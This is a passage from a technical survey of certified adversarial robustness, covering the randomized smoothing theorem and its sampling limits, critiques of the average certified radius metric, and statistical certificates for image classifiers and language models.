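Take any base model f. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f predicts most often when random noise is added to the input x again and again:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + ε) = c

The noise ε is drawn separately for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Researchers usually set σ to 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically moves an ImageNet picture of 150,528 values a straight-line distance of about 194, roughly 100 times the largest radius that the usual procedure can certify at this noise level.

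If the top class has probability p under the noise, no change to x shorter than R in the straight-line norm can alter g's prediction, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. For a noise level of 0.5:

| Probability of top class | Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
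| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

This is a shortened formula. The full theorem also uses the probability q of the runner-up class:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Most papers replace q with 1 − p, its largest possible value, which can only make the radius smaller. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can certify an input even when p is below one half. With noise 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.45 and a runner-up probability of 0.15, the full formula gives a radius of 0.23, while the simplified formula can't certify the input. Two papers can therefore report different radii for the same model and votes.

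### Why the theorem holds

The noisy copies form a cloud around x. An attacker who changes x to x + δ shifts the cloud by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so f's outputs on one limit its possible outputs on the other.

Suppose f gives the top class on 90 percent of the original cloud. The top class's share of the shifted cloud is lowest when the other 10 percent of answers lie where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original one. With normal noise, this relative density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The worst possible f is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ, with the 10 percent of the original cloud furthest in that direction beyond it.

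When the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5, that boundary lies 0.64 from x. Shifting the cloud 0.3 toward the boundary lowers the top class's share from 90 to 75 percent, and shifting it 0.64 lowers the share to 50 percent, where the vote is tied. A shift δ directly toward the boundary lowers the share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Any other base model that starts from 90 percent keeps at least this share after a shift of the same size.

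The argument also shows that p alone can't guarantee a larger radius, since the linear classifier changes its prediction just beyond R. For the linear model 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 at the point (2, 1), the exact distance to the decision boundary was 1.0. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the top class has probability 0.977, and the theorem gives the same radius, 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.

The guarantee is strongest in the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm. Dividing R by the square root of the number of input values gives a guarantee in the ℓ∞ norm, but for an ImageNet image this reduces a radius of 1.0 to about 0.66/255 per pixel value.

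### Sampling, abstention and the ceiling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius that follows from the bound. Otherwise abstain.

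Each radius therefore has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being too large. On a test set of 10,000 images, about ten radii could be too large.

Small samples are expensive in terms of radius. If 99 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.911, and at noise 0.5 the radius is 0.67 instead of 1.16. If 99,000 of 100,000 agree, the loss is under 2 percent. Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about p, which puts a ceiling on the radius:

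| Noisy copies | Ceiling | Ceiling at noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

The largest radius that can be certified grows very slowly with the number of noisy copies of the input, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. A model that never changes its answer has an infinite minimal distance, but at σ = 0.5 the usual procedure certifies it only up to a radius of 1.91.

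The main results of Cohen and colleagues list 0.5 as the best noise level for certifying ImageNet pictures at radius 2.0. This is a slip, because that radius is above the ceiling for noise 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) pairs the same result with an ordinary accuracy of 44 percent, which is the figure for noise 1.0.

Budgets also differ between papers. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 copies for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for some experiments on CIFAR-100. At its noise level of 0.25, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.80 with 10,000 copies and 0.62 with 1,000, compared with 0.95 with 100,000. A model tested with either smaller budget would therefore have a certified accuracy of zero at a radius of 0.9, however robust it was.

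### The certificate covers the vote, not the base model

Suppose a base model with one input predicts class A everywhere except between 0.010 and 0.011, where it predicts B. At x = 0 with noise 0.5, only about 8 noisy copies in 10,000 land in that interval. The probability of A is 0.9992, so the vote's certified radius is 1.58, but the base model's prediction changes at a distance of 0.01. A company that certified the vote and then ran the base model alone to save time would have no guarantee.

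Every prediction therefore takes many runs of the base model. Certifying an ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics card. Prediction without certification needs fewer noisy copies of the picture and took 0.15 seconds with 100 of them, but the sampled vote was too close to decide on 12 percent of pictures, so the model abstained. It abstained on 4 percent with 1,000 copies and 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which can't flip the ideal vote but can bring it so close to a tie that the sampled version usually abstains.

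Noise also lowers accuracy. Carlini and colleagues used a classifier that labels 88.6 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly without smoothing. Smoothing reduced this to 82.8 percent at a noise level of 0.25, 77.1 percent at 0.5 and 60.0 percent at 1.0.

The theorem holds for any base model, but it gives almost no useful guarantees for one trained without noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed a CIFAR-10 network with noise 0.5. With ordinary training, the smoothed classifier was correct without abstaining on 8.4 percent of images, fewer than random guessing would get right. Training on noisy images raised this to 63.4 percent.

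### One model, several noise levels

The noise level determines which radii a model can certify. Sun and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network at three noise levels, using plain training on noisy images. The last four columns give the certified accuracy in percent at each radius.

| Noise | Average certified radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.486 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
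| 0.5 | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 6.0 |

The curves cross, with noise 0.25 best at small radii and 1.0 best at large ones. The average is highest at 0.5, even though 0.5 is not the best of the three at any radius in the table. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains why the average eventually falls as noise increases. More noise multiplies Φ⁻¹(p) by a larger number, but it also shrinks the regions where narrow classes win the vote, until some of those regions vanish. In that paper's experiments, the average peaked between noise 0.5 and 1.0, which fits these figures.

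### The case against the average

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can reach any average certified radius, given enough noisy copies of each image. It predicts that class for every copy, so each image of that class gets the largest radius possible for that number of copies, and this maximum grows without limit as the number of copies increases.

On CIFAR-10 this is possible in principle but impractical. With ten equally common classes, noise 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the one-class classifier scores 0.19. It would need more than 10²⁹ copies to match the 0.562 of plain noise training. Raising the noise is a far easier way to increase its score, because noise never changes this classifier's answer. At a noise level of 2.5, it scores 0.95 with the usual 100,000 copies, above the best score of 0.844 in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison. Papers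 normally compare methods at equal noise, which prevents a classifier from gaining an advantage this way.

Their toy case shows the problem at budgets closer to real ones. It has two equally common classes and a noise level of 1. One classifier always names the same class, so it is wrong on half of the data. The other is right on every input, with 90 percent of the votes each time. The table gives their average certified radii.

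| Noisy copies | Always the same class | Right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order flips twice. The margins at 100 and 200 copies are below 1 percent, so the exact crossing points matter little, but the one-class classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies. Ranking by certified accuracy is more sensible. At a radius of 0.5, it is 50 percent for the one-class classifier and 100 percent for the other at all three budgets.

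This happens because the inverse normal function gets steeper as p approaches 1. With 100,000 copies, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 takes nine more correct votes per thousand and adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius. An image that the model always gets wrong needs 760 more correct votes per thousand for the same gain, and its radius stays at zero while p is below one half.

Sun and colleagues then looked for the effect in published training methods. MACER trains the model to enlarge its certified radii, SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples, and Consistency penalises disagreement between noisy copies. SmoothMix and CAT-RS adjust how confident the model becomes on different images. The last row is Sun and colleagues' own method, built to exploit the average certified radius. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at noise 0.5, and certified accuracy is given in percent at each radius.

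| Training | Average certified radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 4.8 |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 12.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 12.9 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 16.0 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 20.5 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 20.6 |
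| Discarding hard images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

The model with the best average has the lowest accuracy at radius 0, more than 9 points below plain noise training. But at radius 0.5 and above, every other method beats plain noise training. Someone who needs protection at radius 1.0 is better off with the methods at the bottom of the table, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress. They object that the average doesn't show what was given up for that progress, and give the example of a face recognition model that scores well but never learns some difficult faces.

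For the method in the last row, they trained normally for the first 70 of 150 passes through the data. They then threw out every training image with p below 0.4, which left 80 percent of the images at noise 0.5 and 58 percent at noise 1.0. They showed the model the easiest remaining images more often and searched for noise that would still fool it.

The method sets a clear record only at noise 1.0, where it averaged 0.843 over three runs and CAT-RS scored 0.815. At noise 0.5, the averages were 0.759 and 0.757, and at 0.25 the new method was slightly behind, at 0.561 against 0.562. On ImageNet it came close to the best average but did not beat it. A tie is enough for the argument, because it shows that a model can match the scores reached through years of research even when its training ignores part of the data.

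The paper's breakdown of the three steps only partly supports the explanation that neglecting hard images lowers accuracy at radius 0. At noise 0.5, discarding those images without the other two steps gave 68.4 percent accuracy at radius 0, almost the same as plain noise training, and better results at larger radii. Accuracy at radius 0 dropped only when the search for misleading noise was added. At noise 1.0, however, discarding alone lowered it by almost 5 points.

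The average certified radius has influenced how researchers claim progress. Sun and colleagues reviewed papers from four leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found 13 that proposed general smoothing methods. Ten of these customised the model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of the ten based that claim on the average certified radius alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

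### What to report instead

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. When everyone uses the same number of copies and failure probability, they suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing the noise level separately for each. This is useful for comparing training methods, but a buyer should read it more carefully because the figures in one row may come from several models. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues include 49 percent at radius 0.5 and 12 percent at radius 3.0, but the model that reaches 49 percent can't certify anything at 3.0, and the one that reaches 12 percent labels only 44 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

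When users can process different numbers of noisy copies per image, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set, measured with about 100,000 copies per image. Anyone can then calculate the certified accuracy for another number of copies without running the model again. Suppose a user with a small device can process only 100 copies per image, accepts a failure probability of 1 percent and needs a radius of 0.5 at noise 1.0. An image then needs p of at least 0.81 to be certified. For Sun and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 model, 31.6 percent of images meet this threshold, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6 percent.

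Comparing distributions of p doesn't always show which of two models is better. One model is better than another only if it has at least as many images above every value of p from 0.5 to 1. At noise 0.5, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix by this rule, but neither beats plain noise training, which has more images with p just above 0.5. The rule also applies only to models with the same noise level, because doubling the noise doubles the radius for the same p.

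Nobody seems to have published a defence of the average certified radius, but researchers still use it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, define it as one of their two measures and claim a record of 2.886 on handwritten digits at noise 1.0. They used 10,000 noisy copies, so no classifier could have scored above 3.20. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) also treats the average radius as a main quantity. Other recent papers follow the advice more closely. *RRISE* (2026), which predicts radii with a second model, reports both the distribution of radii and certified accuracy, while Lin and colleagues give certified accuracy at five radii. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* gives it at only one radius, 0.25, so its result again depends on a single chosen size.

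### Results in 2025 and 2026

The biggest recent advance was to remove noise from the noisy copies before classifying them. Carlini and colleagues pass each copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and then through an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the two together act as the base model, and neither needs retraining. *DensePure* (2022) repeats the denoising several times per copy, which takes more computation but certifies more images.

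Hedayatnia and colleagues observe that one-step denoising leaves errors the classifier wasn't trained on, so they search for the noise that leads to the most confusing results and train the classifier on those. The table compares these methods' certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, by radius. Except in the last row, each figure is the best across noise levels.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
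|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| One-step denoising (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Repeated denoising (2022) | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| Training on denoising errors (2025) | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
| Noise chosen per image (2025) | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |

At radius 1.0, even the 2022 figures are far above the 22.4 percent that the Lipschitz network LipNeXt reaches. However, LipNeXt's guarantee is certain and takes one run of the network instead of thousands, and the denoising methods use extra training data.

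Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best ImageNet results, but their comparison omits *DensePure*, which scored higher at three of the five radii in the table. They also certified only 100 images, so their score of 74 percent has a margin of error of almost 9 points either way. On CIFAR-10 they certified 500 images and report 54.6 percent at radius 0.75 and 46.6 percent at 1.0, both higher than any earlier result they list. At 0.25 and 0.5, the best 2022 results from Carlini and colleagues, 79.3 and 65.5 percent, are still higher.

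Results for the same method vary a lot between papers. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 71.1 percent certified accuracy for one-step denoising. *DensePure* lists 74.0 percent for the same method with the same models, and Hedayatnia and colleagues got 62 percent with a smaller classifier and no run at noise 0.25. These differences are larger than many of the reported improvements.

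The last row of the table comes from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) by Sun, Mao and Vechev, two of whom led the criticism of the average. Their method picks a noise level for each image, so that one model can cover small and large radii. An attacker might alter the image to change the choice of noise, so they smooth the chooser as well and certify only up to the smaller of the chooser's and the classifier's radii. The proof has been formalised in Lean, a computer proof checker. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, against 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

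At most radii, the dual method certifies a higher percentage of images than an earlier method that also varies the noise. It does less well against a fixed noise level. In the same paper, one-step denoising with noise fixed at 0.5 certifies 64.4, 52.4 and 34.8 percent of ImageNet images at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, more than the dual method at each radius. But the dual method still certifies 17.0 percent at radius 2.0, where a model with noise 0.5 certifies none.

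Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, vary the noise between pixels. The certified region then becomes a stretched ball, and its ordinary certified radius is the distance from the center to the boundary in the narrowest direction. With two pixels and noise multipliers of 0.5 and 2, the region has the same area as a circle of radius R, but the guarantee against changes in any direction reaches only 0.5R. A score based on the region's size can't be compared with ordinary certified radii until it is converted to this narrowest distance.

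*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) tries to avoid the thousands of runs that sampling requires by training a second network to predict how the votes would split. Its radii were larger than the sampled ones for 19 to 23 percent of test images, by about 30 percent on average, so they are estimates rather than certificates.

Lin and colleagues report the highest figures, including a certified accuracy of 75.2 percent on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, for a network trained without noise. Their method treats the network as if it were linear around the image, derives an approximate distribution of its outputs under noise, and draws the 100,000 samples from that distribution. This takes 0.7 seconds per image instead of 9.8. The method cut the time for one network from 691 seconds to 1.4 on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer.

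The approximation is faster, but it weakens the guarantee. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. Lin and colleagues prove that part of this difference is small when the outputs vary little, but noise of 0.5 gives little assurance of that on a network not trained for it. In their own comparison on this kind of network, sampling real noisy copies certified 8.4 percent of images at radius 0 and none at radius 1.0, while the approximation gave 85.4 and 75.2 percent. For most of the images, then, the approximate p was above one half when the real votes did not support it, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives those images no certified radius.

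## Statistical certificates over a stated range of inputs

The certificates so far cover every change up to some size around a single input. A statistical certificate covers many inputs at once but gives a weaker guarantee, an upper bound on the failure rate. To calculate it, a tester fixes a distribution of inputs, draws a sample, counts the failures, and finds the highest failure rate compatible with that count at a stated confidence. Randomized smoothing also bounds a rate by sampling, but it converts the bound into a radius around one input, whereas a statistical certificate reports the bound itself. The method needs only a model's outputs, so it works for large language models, which verifiers are far from being able to handle.

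### A thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the bound:

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.00299

If a model passes 1,000 random trials without a failure, the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 0.3 percent, because a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5 percent of the time. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n at this confidence level, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million such trials.

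When some trials fail, testers usually use the Clopper–Pearson method of 1934, which sets the upper bound at the failure rate that would give so few failures only 5 percent of the time. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies it to filters for malicious prompts and states the main assumption, that the examples are independent draws from the distribution in question. Small samples give weak bounds. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a study of when language models should decline to answer, no errors in 41 trials gives an upper bound of 7 percent, and no errors in 22 gives 13 percent.

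The bound does not cover the worst case. A model with a failure rate of 0.2 percent passes 1,000 trials without a failure about one time in seven. Over a million requests, it would fail about 2,000 times, and an attacker who found a failing input could use it repeatedly.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose a model fails on every prompt in Welsh, and Welsh makes up 0.1 percent of the test distribution. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37 percent chance of containing no Welsh. A customer in Wales who writes 20 percent of their prompts in Welsh would see a failure rate of at least 20 percent, despite a valid certificate that the rate on the test distribution is at most 0.3 percent.

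Selecting the best result also invalidates the guarantee. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model that each fail 0.3 percent of the time, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show no failures in its test. To keep the guarantee valid, the developer can test the chosen version on a fresh sample or divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error among the versions.

Runs without failures are also of little use for ranking models. Two models that both pass 1,000 trials get the same bound, even if one fails 20 times as often as the other. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower bound on the rate of harmful responses is zero whenever the sample contains none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a distribution that makes harmful responses more common, then weights each response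 by how likely the original model was to produce it. This can estimate the rate of rare failures from fewer samples, but the experiments cover only single questions and models without intermediate reasoning.

### Probably approximately global robustness

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, apply this kind of reasoning to the minimal adversarial distance. They want a guarantee for the whole data distribution, but it can't hold for every possible input. As *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) observes, no non-trivial classifier is robust everywhere, because some inputs lie right beside a decision boundary. Blohm and colleagues therefore consider only predictions above a chosen confidence and allow a small share of exceptions. The procedure has four steps:

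1. Draw inputs independently from the data distribution.
2. Record the model's confidence in its prediction for each input.
3. Run a local robustness oracle, which is an attack or a verifier that returns a distance to the nearest counterexample.
4. For any confidence level κ, find the smallest distance ρ among the sampled inputs with at least that confidence.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, the following then holds for a new input:

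Pr(distance < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ) < ε / p_min

Here ε sets the precision, and p_min is the smallest share of inputs that must reach a confidence level for the statement to apply to that level.

The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, because steps 2 and 3 reduce every image to two numbers, a distance and a confidence. For a given κ and ρ, the exceptions have distance below ρ and confidence of at least κ, so they form a simple region of a two-dimensional plot. The sample must include a point from every such region whose probability is at least ε. The number of points this takes depends on how complicated the regions are, and they are equally simple for a small digit and a large photograph.

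For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires 989,534 images. If the tester fixed one pair of κ and ρ in advance, the calculation for clean runs would require about 53,000 images, so covering all pairs at once takes about 19 times as many. With p_min = 0.01, the final guarantee allows exceptions for up to 1 percent of the sufficiently confident predictions.

High dimensions still make the oracle difficult to run. With a verifier as the oracle, one run at a looser setting that required only 31,635 images took 8 minutes for a digit classifier with 39,000 parameters and about 245 minutes for one with 1.7 million. For the CIFAR-10 networks, Blohm and colleagues used an attack instead, so those guarantees cover only the distances that this attack would find on new images.

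Blohm and colleagues made 230 runs on 40 networks and checked each result on 10,000 unseen test images. In 211 runs, the test images were consistent with the guarantee at every confidence level. The violations in the other 19 were small, with at most 1.7 percent exceptions where the guarantee allowed 1 percent. At the highest confidence levels, only about 100 test images count, so two exceptions are enough for a violation. They trace most of the inconsistent runs to particular splits of the data. Without those splits, 5 of 180 runs were inconsistent, or 2.8 percent, against a permitted 1 percent.

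The sampling is a bigger weakness. Blohm and colleagues didn't have a million fresh images, so they added random noise to images held back from training. For CIFAR-10, they held back 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, so each appeared about 99 times in slightly different forms. Their formula assumes independent images, and with 10,000 of those it would support only ε = 0.0072. The guarantee would then allow exceptions for up to 72 percent of confident predictions instead of 1 percent. The test results are far better than that, but they are empirical evidence and not part of the certificate.

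Blohm and colleagues also prove what happens when the sampled distribution differs from the real one. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. The guarantee then weakens to:

(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ)

At the stricter setting, a difference of 0.1 percentage points raises the bound from 1 percent to 12 percent. A difference of 0.5 points raises it above 100 percent, so the certificate provides no information.

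### Earlier work on random changes

Older work on probabilistic robustness mostly studied how often a random change alters a prediction. In 2019, Mangal, Nori and Orso proposed requiring robustness only with high probability over the inputs a network is likely to receive. *PRoA* (2022) tests a network against random transformations and keeps sampling until a statistical test is conclusive, so the tester doesn't have to fix the sample size in advance. *gRoMA* (2023) estimates the probability of encountering an adversarial input separately for each output class.

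*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) draws inputs from a generator, as GREAT Score does, and changes each one at random. It runs a computationally intensive estimator of rare failures on some of the inputs and uses a linear model to predict the risk for the others. The result is a curve over the whole distribution, but the linear model makes it an estimate rather than a certificate.

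Random changes to an input are much less likely to alter a model's prediction than changes chosen by an attacker. For example, if a 784-pixel digit lies at a straight-line distance of 1 from a linear classifier's boundary, a random change of length 5 crosses the boundary only about once in 100 million tries, because almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to it. An attacker can cross it with a change barely longer than 1. *PRoA* calls the two kinds of guarantee "chance-case" and "worst-case" certification and leaves the gap between them to future work. Blohm and colleagues narrow this gap by running an attack or a verifier at every sampled input.

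*PROSAC* (2025) also combines sampled inputs with attacks to compare image classifiers. It tests whether a model's failure rate under a given attack is below a chosen limit. Vision transformers generally did better than ResNets, an older design, and large models did better than small ones. These rankings hold only for the attacks tested.

### Comparing language models

*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) certifies how often a language model answers questions correctly from text in its prompt. The questions come from knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts that link, for example, a drug to a disease. A program picks a path through the graph and asks the model what lies at the end of it. The prompt contains several possible answers and passages about the items along the path. In the harder version, the program also shuffles the information and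 adds passages about related but irrelevant items.

Each specification is a set of questions built from one starting item. For each, Chaudhary and colleagues sampled 250 prompts and computed a 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of a correct answer. The table gives the average lower and upper bounds over all specifications, in percent. The Phi-3 and Llama results are for the 16-bit versions.

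| Model | General, plain | General, distractors | Medicine, plain | Medicine, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89 | 64–75 | 97–100 | 92–98 |
| GPT-4o | 80–89 | 62–74 | 97–100 | 85–95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72–83 | 43–56 | 96–99 | 89–96 |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 54–66 | 33–45 | 93–98 | 75–85 |
| Llama (11B) | 50–63 | 33–45 | 91–97 | 84–92 |
| Phi-3 (3B) | 50–61 | 32–45 | 85–92 | 70–81 |
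| Llama (3B) | 43–55 | 27–39 | 80–89 | 70–80 |
| Llama (1B) | 30–41 | 22–33 | 43–56 | 39–52 |

On general knowledge with distractors, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are clearly ahead of the other six models, but their intervals don't separate the two. The intervals clearly separate 14 of the 28 pairs of models in that column. The order also depends on the subject. Gemini 1.5 Flash is far behind GPT-4o on general knowledge with distractors, but its interval is slightly higher than GPT-4o's on the medical version.

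Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that one model is better than another when its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. They give Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama (11B) as an example that holds in every setting, but in both medical columns Gemini's lower bound equals Llama's upper bound after rounding. The published version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), describes the results as the "first formal performance hierarchies" among these models. The intervals support a hierarchy of groups of models, but not a complete ranking.

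Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. Suppose both answer the same 250 prompts, and A gets 180 right and B gets 165. Their intervals, roughly 66 to 77 percent and 60 to 72 percent, overlap. But if A is right on every prompt that B answers correctly, the models differ on only 15 prompts, and A is right on all of them. If neither model were better, the chance of A being right on all 15 would be 1 in 32,768. Comparing models prompt by prompt on the same prompts can therefore show which is better in many close cases.

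The averaged intervals are also wider than necessary for comparing average performance. For general knowledge, Chaudhary and colleagues used 50 starting items, which makes 12,500 answers per model in each column, enough to estimate a model's average over those items to within about one percentage point. That estimate is less informative about other items, especially because the researchers selected starting items with many links or densely connected surroundings.

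They also compare the certificates with an ordinary fixed test, whose scores approach or exceed the average upper bounds. They take this as a sign that benchmarks inflate performance. But the fixed test left out the distractors and the shuffling. On the plain general-knowledge questions, its scores fall inside the certified intervals for all eight models. The large drop comes from harder questions, which an ordinary benchmark could also include.

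The same approach can certify other properties. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model responds without bias to sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention.

### Conversations and hostile prompts

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extended the method to conversations in which a user tries to obtain dangerous information over several turns. A specification is a probability distribution over sequences of questions. They sampled 50 conversations per specification and computed 95 percent intervals for the chance of a harmful response.

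With 50 samples, an interval is 7 percentage points wide if no conversation fails and 29 points wide if half do. These intervals are narrow enough to distinguish the safest of the six models from the riskiest, whose failure rate had a lower bound above 70 percent in one setting, but they are often too wide to distinguish models with similar failure rates. Another language model judged whether each response was harmful, and the intervals don't account for its errors.

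Some guarantees weaken quickly as conversations get longer. If a proof guarantees only that each turn is safe with 99 percent probability, multiplying the bounds gives a guaranteed probability that the whole conversation is safe of 82 percent for 20 turns and 37 percent for 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping similar conversation states and modelling how the safety margin changes between turns. Wang and colleagues avoid the multiplication by treating each whole conversation as one sample.

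### Who chooses the distribution

In all of these comparisons, the researchers chose the distribution, and that choice can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose model A fails on 0.1 percent of easy prompts and 10 percent of hard ones, while model B fails on 1 percent of easy prompts and 2 percent of hard ones. A fails less often than B if 5 percent of prompts are hard (0.6 percent versus 1.05 percent), but more often if half are hard (5.05 percent versus 1.5 percent). With enough samples, a tester could certify either ranking, depending on the distribution chosen.

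Wang and colleagues found that the effect can be large. For one model and one subject, the typical intervals under two of their distributions don't overlap, and the two riskiest models swap ranks depending on the distribution. Three of the six researchers worked at Amazon, which also funded the work, and Amazon's own model was among the two safest. Nothing suggests that they chose the distributions to favour it, but a company that certifies its own product would have an incentive to choose favourable ones.

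*Lumos* (2025) makes the choice easier to inspect. It is a programming language for describing distributions of prompts, so another tester can read the specification, change it and rerun the test. At 95 percent confidence, the certificates give intervals up to about 14 percentage points wide with 200 samples, or 6 with 1,000. Language models can also write the specifications, which makes new ones easy to produce, but someone still has to check whether the prompts resemble those the model will receive in use.

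## Whether different scores rank models the same way

If two scores put models in the same order, a tester can use the one that takes less computation. The clearest way to check a score is on networks small enough for an exact solver to find the true order. On the two toy networks in Weng and colleagues' certification paper, the proved bounds gave the right order and the attack gave the wrong one. On other networks with exact answers, the attack was right and the bounds were wrong.

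### Small networks with exact answers

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared an ordinary digit classifier of fewer than 100 hidden neurons with an adversarially trained copy. For each of 10 images, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack towards each of the nine wrong classes. They then used an exact solver to search for closer adversarial examples until they knew the minimal distance to within 0.001.

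The solver finished on both networks in only 35 of the 90 cases. These are the average distances for those cases in the largest-coordinate norm:

| Network | Attack | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Hardened | 0.180 | 0.165 |

The attack overestimated the distance by 11 to 12 percent on average, and on many images the exact distance was 30 or 40 percent shorter. The average error was about the same for both networks, so it barely affected the comparison. The hardened network's average distance was 4.3 times the ordinary network's when measured by the attack and 4.2 times when measured exactly. However, hardening shortened the distance in 7 of the 35 finished cases, and the results for the 55 unfinished cases are unknown.

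*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computed the exact share of test digits on which a network is robust and compared it with the results of projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack repeatedly moves an image in the direction that raises the model's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. The table shows the paper's error rates converted to accuracies, in percent. Each row is a separate network trained to resist changes of the size shown. The certified figures come from earlier, looser proofs.

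| Network | Size | Attacked accuracy | Exact share | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 94.18 |
| Small | 0.2 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 82.50 |
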